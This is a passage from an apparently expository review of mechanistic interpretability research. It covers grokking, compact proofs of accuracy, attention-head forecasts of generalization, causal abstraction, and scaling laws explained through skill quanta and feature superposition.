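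Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the idea of a threshold by training networks on data in which 10 percent of the answers were random. With no weight decay, the network memorized everything, including the wrong answers, and failed on new sums. With weight decay of λ = 0.0005 it generalized and ignored the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it couldn't learn at all. Almost any account of weight decay would predict that order. The activity inside the network is better evidence, since most neurons shrank toward zero and the few that grew were concentrated on a single frequency. For the logical operation XOR, the same method correctly predicted before training which frequencies would appear.

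He and colleagues also worked out what the finished neurons compute together. If the neurons square their inputs, every frequency has equally many neurons and the phases are evenly spread, the score for answer c is proportional to

−1 + (P/2)·[c = x + y] + (P/4)·([c = 2x] + [c = 2y]),

where each bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds modulo P and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer scores 2.5. The answers 6 and 3, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 0.75, and all the others score −1. The feature description therefore predicts which wrong answers should come second, something that an accuracy figure can't do.

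It also predicts that only the even part of the activation function matters when the phases are evenly spread, because the part that changes sign with its input cancels across neurons. He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU and swapped in other functions without retraining. With the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With x or x³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. It would have been hard to predict from the weights alone which functions would preserve accuracy.

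During the memorization stage, when He and colleagues held back a quarter of the sums, test accuracy first fell from about 5 percent to zero. The network began with sums whose mirror image, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5, was also in the training set, and it got worse on the others. To study the stage after memorization, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulated simplified equations in which the training loss is always exactly zero, so only the size of the weights can improve. Generalization still appeared after about 1,000 steps, together with circles of equal size in perpendicular planes. This supports the view that weight decay drives the change after memorization, because nothing else in the simulation could drive it.

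### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

Running a modular-addition network on all 12,769 sums is enough to certify its performance. This becomes impossible when the set of inputs is large enough, but understanding the features might provide a shortcut. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* measured the size of this shortcut in networks that find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. These networks have about 17 million possible inputs, still just few enough to check one by one.

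The networks have one attention head and no other nonlinear layer, and the mechanism is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest usually dominates, and the network then copies whatever the head attends to. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy, and wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. They also checked the approach on 604 networks for lists of other lengths. Each strategy is a computation on the weights that returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Some typical results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

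| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full mechanism, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs so much less checking because attention takes a weighted average. To cover a list of four numbers, it is enough to check simpler lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. If the network gets all of those right, it also gets the original list right.

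The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by taking the worst case of different parts of the calculation separately, which is where it loses accuracy. Suppose the lead of the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z). The worst case for f may occur at y = 5 and the worst case for g at y = 50, and a proof that treats them separately has to allow for both at once. The refinement in the table moves the average of g over z into f before taking the two worst cases. If g barely depends on z, little of it remains outside f, so using inconsistent values of y loses little accuracy. This change to the proof doubled the guarantee without any change to the networks.

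Even the shortest proofs use every weight, but they don't require running the network on every input. The researchers also estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained, and got about 4,000 to 8,000 for the proofs that use the full mechanism. The network has about 8,300 weights, going by its stated dimensions. So the interpretation made the proof tens of millions of times shorter than brute force, but it didn't replace the weights with a handful of variables.

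The attention calculation shows why the proof is hard to shorten further. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and a single pattern, "attend more to larger numbers," describes it almost perfectly. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices without multiplying them out. Each simplification leaves a small, patternless remainder, and a worst-case proof has to allow for these errors compounding.

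Multiplying the four matrices involves three successive sums of 32 terms each. In the worst case, every term has the same sign and the sums multiply the error by roughly 32³, or about 33,000. If the signs were random, most of the terms would cancel and the factor would be about 180. The researchers found a similar gap of several orders of magnitude between the bound and the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

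### A bound for the nonlinear layer

Nanda and colleagues identified what goes into the layer of 512 neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues filled this gap for their simpler transformer. Within one frequency, each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, apart from a factor that depends only on a − b, is

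∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a + b − c),

where the integral runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the score that the task needs.

This reduces a question about 512 neurons to a textbook question about the accuracy of a rectangle sum. ReLU splits into a linear part, which can be handled separately, and an absolute-value part. For the absolute-value part, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error has a bound that depends only on its width and how far off center it is. Adding these bounds takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound on the total error that holds for every a, b and c.

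For the four key frequencies of their main network, Yip and colleagues proved that the relative error in the layer's approximation of an integral was at most 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48. The actual errors, measured by running every input, were 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. A bound below 1 is informative because an error of 1 would be as large as the signal itself. But these bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, and they don't guarantee that the network gets any particular fraction of sums right.

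### Typical cases instead of worst cases

The compact-proofs paper points to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu as a route to typical-case guarantees. They proposed formalizing the presumption of independence, the assumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

We can try this by hand on the rectangle sums. The network has 512 neurons and four key frequencies, so each frequency has roughly 128 rectangles. The proof adds their errors as if they all had the same sign. If the signs were independent, the total would be smaller by a factor of √128, or about 11. Dividing the proven bounds by 11 gives estimates of 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04. These are close to the measured errors, and much closer than the proven bounds are. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the proof also loosens the bounds in other ways, such as by assuming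 the steepest possible slope everywhere.

The same network also shows how the presumption can fail. In most neurons, the main frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the input, and it would be natural to treat the rest as noise. But the signal from the main frequency is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which nearly vanishes for some pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the largest leftover component is usually a wave at exactly twice the main frequency, with a phase tied to the main one. It adds a term proportional to

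−cos(w(a − b)) · cos w(a + b − c),

and this term favors the right answer most strongly for just those pairs where the main signal disappears. A formula that includes the vanishing factor explains 86 percent of the variance in the network's scores, while the plain wave that Nanda and colleagues described explains 98 percent, because the small component fills in the gaps.

This is much like the dangerously irrelevant features that Greenspan and colleagues warn about. An analyst who ranked components by size would discard the double-frequency waves, and one who assumed independence would estimate that they average out. Here their hidden pattern helps the network, so the estimate would only be too pessimistic about some sums. In another network, discarded components of the same size could add up against the right answer on a few inputs, and the estimate would miss this.

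## Attention patterns that forecast how small transformers generalize

Most of the modular-addition networks learned the same algorithm. But training data often fit more than one rule, so two networks that give the same answers on all familiar inputs can give different answers on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on such ambiguous data. They then tried to use only each network's internal activity on familiar inputs to forecast which rule it had learned.

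### Counting and nesting

Each network reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both rules are easy to check with a running balance, which is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule requires the balance to end at zero, and the nesting rule also requires it never to drop below zero.

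| String | Running balance | Counting | Nesting | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | training |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | test only |

The training set contained equal numbers of the first two kinds, so either rule classified every training string correctly. The third kind appeared only in a test set of 1,000 strings. A network that accepts all of these is counting, and one that rejects them all is following the nesting rule.

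The 270 networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the kinds they were trained on, but their results on the test strings varied widely. Of the 90 one-layer networks, 61 accepted every test string, and none learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended toward nesting, and three-layer networks varied the most. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order shifted the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

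Another 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, followed neither rule on the test strings and instead accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut gives wrong answers on many familiar strings, so the networks must have been doing something else on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. An analyst who kept only the components that matter on familiar data would have discarded the shortcut, a mistake similar to the one Greenspan and colleagues feared with "dangerously irrelevant" features.

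### Hierarchical heads

The network gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues examined the weights that each attention head gives, from that marker, to the positions in the string. They call a position a violation if the running balance there is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if a single cutoff on its weights separates all the violations from all the other positions. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

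Nearly all of these heads are of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give larger weights to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise give larger weights to the other positions. On `())())`, which ends below zero, both types weight the third, fifth and sixth positions more heavily. On `())(()`, which ends at zero, a violation-detecting head weights the third position more heavily, and a sign-matching head the other five. Of the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type.

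The forecast is that a network will follow the nesting rule if at least one of its attention heads is hierarchical on familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, since a network can check nesting without one.

Depth and weight decay also affect which rule a network learns, so hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, might predict the rule as well as attention patterns do. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, where chance is 0.5. When they fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120, hyperparameters scored 0.95 and the hierarchical-head rule 0.85. When they held out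 all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, hyperparameters scored 0.54 and the head rule 0.73.

The second comparison is less impressive than it looks because the hyperparameter forecast was bound to score near chance. The 30 held-out networks share the same depth and weight decay, so that forecast could distinguish them only by the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The 0.73 still shows that the heads reveal differences caused by random starting weights and data order, which hyperparameters cannot capture.

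The forecast also works without any understanding of nesting. Li and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 15 general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight and the share that falls near the end of the string. It scored 0.88 and 0.75, slightly better than the hierarchical heads on both tests. The advantage of using the heads is that their presence is a single yes-or-no fact about a network with 100,000 or more parameters, and there is a reason to expect the forecast to work.

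### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each, trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, a model must turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question that starts with "Does." It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and every training example fits both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," where the first would move "doesn't" and the second would move "does."

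The corresponding head is in the first three layers and, just before the model starts writing the question, gives the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 percent of those mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. About 40 percent of the other 20 models did too, calculated from the reported figures. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model follows, but the forecast is right for about 72 percent of the models, compared with about 67 percent for guessing "main clause" every time. All 79 models share the same hyperparameters, so those could not provide a competing forecast.

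*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to rank larger networks. The method extracts the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class of object in each style of picture. The classifier's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure based on activations. But the classifiers differ in architecture and training method, and the parenthesis experiment shows how much such choices can predict on their own.

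### Removing the heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the parenthesis networks depend on their hierarchical heads by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. If a hierarchical pattern helps a network apply the nesting rule, erasing it should make the network accept more of the test strings.

This happened in networks with violation-detecting heads, but networks with sign-matching heads did the opposite and rejected more of the test strings than before. The sign-matching pattern was interfering with the rule that its presence predicts. Erasing patterns one head at a time had the same effects, but smaller.

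A variable can predict an outcome even if it reduces that outcome. More fire engines at a fire predict more damage, even though the engines limit the damage, because larger fires draw more engines and destroy more. Similarly, something in training may produce both the nesting rule and the sign-matching heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads could be a side effect of learning the rule, or that they could help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

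The result holds for heads sorted by their behavior on the test strings. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to favoring violations on the test strings. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as the forecast does, erasing the patterns tended to weaken nesting for both types. So the heads that suppress the rule are not exactly the ones used in the forecast, although heads identified on the test strings also correlate with nesting. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed the choice of rule by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that an attention pattern can predict how a model generalizes without causing it, and don't expect such reversals to be common.

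Erasing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the effect on familiar strings was weakly correlated with the effect on test strings, at 0.24. A network may have backup components that work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. If so, finding no change on familiar data after removing a component is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

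### Forecasting individual errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal variables make better forecasts. They tried to predict which answers from one language model with eight billion parameters would be wrong. In one of their five tasks, the model must determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had identified parts of the activations that encode the comparisons with the bounds. These parts are causal in that overwriting one with its value from another prompt changes the model's answer as the arithmetic requires.

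Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses such overwriting to make forecasts. Suppose the new prompt gives prices in lira instead of dollars. The method copies the encoded comparison from the lira prompt into several dollar prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts change as they should, the model probably compared the lira prices correctly, and the method forecasts a correct answer to the lira prompt.

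Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict errors from activations. The scores again show how often a forecast ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one:

| Forecast based on | Familiar prices | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe of non-causal activations | 0.60 | 0.56 |
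| Probe of the last position in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the causal variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The two best probes on familiar prices lost most of their advantage when the currency changed. Probing the causal variables helped only slightly; most of the improvement came from testing whether those variables still played their causal role. Across all tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings. It benefits from researchers' knowledge of the algorithm the model is supposed to use. When they know little about the algorithm, as with multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, it did no better than confidence on familiar questions. On lengthened prompts in an instruction-following task, confidence scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86.

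A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

The two experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Li and colleagues compare networks with different training histories, which can leave many traces, including some that oppose the rule the network learned. Huang and colleagues compare inputs to one network, where an error in a step of the calculation should show up in the variable that carries that step's result. A trace may be good enough for choosing among finished networks. But a developer who trained networks to avoid sign-matching heads could remove the warning sign and leave the rule intact. The forecast would then fail Freeborn's invariance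 test if that change ought not to matter.

Forecasts of this kind are harder when nobody knows the algorithm in advance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In a preliminary test, a probe of the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

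### Causal abstraction

The overwriting experiments belong to a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for neural networks, compares studying them to studying the weather or an economy, because all three consist of many densely connected "microvariables." Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

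τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. An intervention i on the network, such as overwriting some activations, corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. Without interventions, this is the closure condition that Israeli and Goldenfeld tested on cellular automata. Causal abstraction requires the condition to hold after interventions as well.

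Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether they are equal. If only the first pair matches, the answer is no. Replacing B₁ with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match changes the algorithm's answer to yes, because neither pair now counts as matching. If the network implements this algorithm, making the same swap in whatever represents B₁ must also change the network's answer to yes. Researchers score a proposed correspondence between the network and the algorithm by how often their answers agree after such swaps.

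B₁ is easy to find in a small network with hand-picked weights. Two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so their outputs are equal only when x₁ = x₂. In a trained network, no group of neurons in a layer corresponded to B₁, but a rotation of the layer's activations, which mixes the neurons in fixed proportions, revealed it. Distributed alignment search can find such rotations by training, and Huang and colleagues used it to locate their causal variables.

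### Unrestricted mappings

The more freedom a researcher has in choosing the translation τ, the less a match means. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with one part that computes B₁ and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Nothing in it computes B₂, but we can define B₂ as true whenever B₁ and the answer agree, and this always gives the right value. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. With suitably complicated interventions, the circuit then passes as an implementation of the original algorithm.

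Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to almost any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network is large enough and that every input produces different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and produce activations that lead to that output, so the mapping does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

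They also trained such mappings in practice, using language models that had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a flexible enough mapping, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100 percent of swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task during training. The flexible mappings also failed on names missing from their training data, so testing on new inputs exposes at least some false matches.

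Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that these networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives complete control over the network's answers. But they argue that a useful explanation must also predict behavior in new cases, which requires restricting the mappings. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A network will generalize in the same way only if its own processing assigns the right values to B₁ and B₂ for new objects. Geiger and colleagues think this gives some reason to prefer linear mappings, but expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

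Linearity doesn't rule out every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman." In an invented example, one direction in the activations has the value g = −1 for men and +1 for women. Another has the value n, which makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and n = −1 for both nouns. A researcher can describe the same activations by g and v = n − 2g, a linear change of coordinates. For a man, v is 1. Changing g to +1 while holding v fixed raises n to 3, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, but it works only because the chosen coordinates tie g to n.

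*Parasite Features* reports a similar false match for a much more plausible hypothesis, that a language model doing two-digit addition stores whether to carry a one. Using a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers could switch the carry off, so that the model gave 81 for 27 + 64. But when they deleted the two directions involved, accuracy dropped only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so addition hardly depended on them. A successful swap shows that changing a variable can change the answer. Deletion helps show whether the network normally uses that variable, though it can mislead because other components may compensate.

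Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network as it is to its own original. On the name-completion task, the average score for pairs of models was 0.73 within one family of language models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the families, which is consistent with earlier findings that they use different circuits. The measure of similarity allows only linear transformations between networks, so the method still depends on a restriction of the kind Geiger and colleagues call for.

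## Scaling laws derived from the number and overlap of features

The parenthesis and price experiments each tested one rule. A large language model probably uses far too many rules to test individually, so some theorists try to derive its total error from the statistics of its whole population of features or skills.

Developers measure a language model's error by its loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a large body of text. The loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduces it by about the same percentage. Simon and colleagues put these scaling laws in the same category as Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets, which people found by measurement before anyone could derive them. Physicists later derived Boyle's law from the statistics of molecules.

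### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that networks learn the most useful quanta first. They also assume that the share of text that depends on the k-th quantum follows a power law,

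p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0.

Suppose each token depends on exactly one quantum, and the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) Σ p_k,

where the sum runs over all k greater than n. The sum is the share of text that depends on a missing skill. For large n it is close to an integral, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. Therefore

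L − a ∝ n^−α.

Adding skills cannot bring the loss below a, so L − a is the excess loss. If α = 0.1, having ten times as many skills cuts the excess loss by about 21 percent, since 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79. Halving it takes 1,024 times as many skills.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If training data are the limit instead, and a network needs τ examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has D p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. α therefore determines all three exponents, which researchers can measure separately.

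The only coarse variable is n. Michaud and colleagues hope that a theory at this intermediate level could do for deep learning what statistical physics does for matter, by connecting the training of individual weights to the performance of the whole model.

### Evidence for discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. Each input has 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

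The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory gives 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, and the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, but by our calculation that would raise the exponent to only about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap, because the loss falls faster than a power law when few subtasks are left to learn.

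For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Across the first six sizes, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh because it didn't fit the trend. Some tokens had a sudden drop in loss at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that most tokens depend on several quanta. They admit that treating learning as smooth could be simpler. A theory with enough quanta per token can fit almost any gradual curve, so these curves are weak evidence that learning is discrete.

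They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped tokens whose loss responded similarly to small changes in the weights. Many groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall off with a slope of −1.083 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two slopes agree within the error, but the error is more than twice α. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

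Later work has found other problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the model treats skills as independent, though many build on others. The predicted exponent for training steps is also unreliable. In Pythia the measured exponent was between 0.037 and 0.06, below the predicted 0.077, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory's prediction is usually too low. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) corrects the assumption that parameters and data limit learning separately. In its version they jointly determine n, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

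The largest test so far is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, who used more than 110 training runs and models of up to about six billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and called the middle of its drop the token's learning time, τ. The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late. If g is that common shape and p(τ) the distribution of learning times, the speed at which the total loss falls at time t is approximately

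∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

This formula closely matched the measured speed, including when the amount of data or the size of the model replaced training time.

The match shows that the decomposition is accurate, but it doesn't test prediction, because the learning times come from the same loss curves that add up to the total. Fitting one step per token also can't show whether a token is learned in several. Wang and colleagues ran a better test by changing the training. They measured learning times in a reference model, then trained with extra weight on texts containing many tokens that the model was about to learn. The loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster.

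The exponents may be explainable without skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls with the amount of data using two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as context grows. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched results for small language models on two datasets.

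### Ignoring, storing or sharing

In the quantization model, learned skills never get in each other's way. Features in superposition do, because their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that compresses a list x of n feature strengths into m numbers and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i.

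Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get directions of full length, and the right-hand sum grows as those directions overlap. In this case it never pays to store more than m features. The ReLU changes the balance because it sets negative values to zero, which removes negative interference at no cost when only one feature is active.

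The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, at a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, and the importance of the second feature is I times that of the first. If we set the constants b to zero, the average losses are:

| Layout | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Store only the first feature | Ip/3 |
| Store only the second feature | p/3 |
| Store both, in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

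Sharing the dimension causes errors only when both features are active, so the loss from sharing contains p². If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is best when p is below about 18 percent. Above that, the best network represents only the first feature. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, the threshold is the same, but above it the best network represents only the second.

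Elhage and colleagues worked out a similar diagram and found the same three regions in trained networks, with sharp boundaries between them. At a boundary, two layouts have equal losses and the best length for a feature's direction jumps from zero to one, so the transition is first-order, like the one Rubin and colleagues calculated for modular addition. Sharing also depends on how the next layer reads the features. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout without a nonlinearity would leave unexplained at least half the variance of each of the two features.

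With many features, the change becomes gradual. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some of the features and ignored the rest, even though the features were statistically identical. The fraction stored rose continuously with width and reached one at a critical width that grows roughly as

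E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues use the fraction stored as an order parameter, although the fraction ignored fits the usual definition better.

Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from ignored features and depends only weakly on width. Above it, the loss comes from interference and falls approximately as 1/m.

### Why the loss falls as 1/m

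The 1/m is the average squared overlap between two random vectors of length one in m dimensions. To see this, call the vectors u and v, and choose the coordinates so that u points along the first axis. Their overlap u · v is then v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's m coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so the average of v₁² is 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03.

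Training can't improve on this much when there are many more features than dimensions. For ν vectors of length one, the mean squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)).

With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is only 2 percent below the random value.

If feature j is active at strength x, a readout along feature i picks up an unwanted signal of x(W_i · W_j). The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, so its average falls as 1/m, where m is the width, and doubling the width halves the loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that the ReLU and the adjustable constants don't change this exponent.

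Liu and colleagues tested the argument on toy networks with 10,240 features, changing the training rule to make superposition weaker or stronger. When superposition was weak, the networks stored only the most common features. The loss was then the total frequency of the missing features, as in the quantization model, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When superposition was strong, the loss fell with an exponent of 1.01 for frequencies that declined exponentially, 1.0 for a power-law decline and 0.89 for a linear decline. The exponent rises above one if the frequencies are very unequal. When the kth most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), they found that the exponent is roughly 1 or 2α, whichever is larger.

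### Exponents in open language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by its vector in the matrix that produces the model's output. Every vector had nonzero length, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

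They fitted the loss with

L = C/m^γ + L₀,

where C and γ are the same for all models and L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent γ was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind used to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures. Both values are close to one but about two standard errors below it.

The result is impressive for an argument that ignores the weights and nearly everything about language. But an exponent near one isn't specific to superposition. Averaging m independent noisy estimates also gives an error that falls as 1/m, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model of network scaling built on that idea, which they argue applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires. The wider models in these families are usually deeper as well, so the fit can't separate the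 effect of width from that of depth. The overlap measurements support superposition more directly, but they cover only tokens, and a model's more abstract features could be arranged differently.

The exponent also depends heavily on how researchers fit the loss. Parameter counts in these families grow roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.91 for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameters. Michaud and colleagues reported 0.083 for Pythia, one of the same families. Much of the difference probably comes from L₀, the loss due to uncertainty that no model can remove. The 0.083 describes the total loss, whereas the quantization model's formula applies only to the excess over L₀. If α were 0.36, the predicted slope for the groups of tokens would be −1.36. The measured −1.24 is within 0.2 of that too, so the result is consistent with both 0.083 and 0.36.

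Liu and colleagues expect the law to matter less for models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have increased depth more than width.

### Averaging over features

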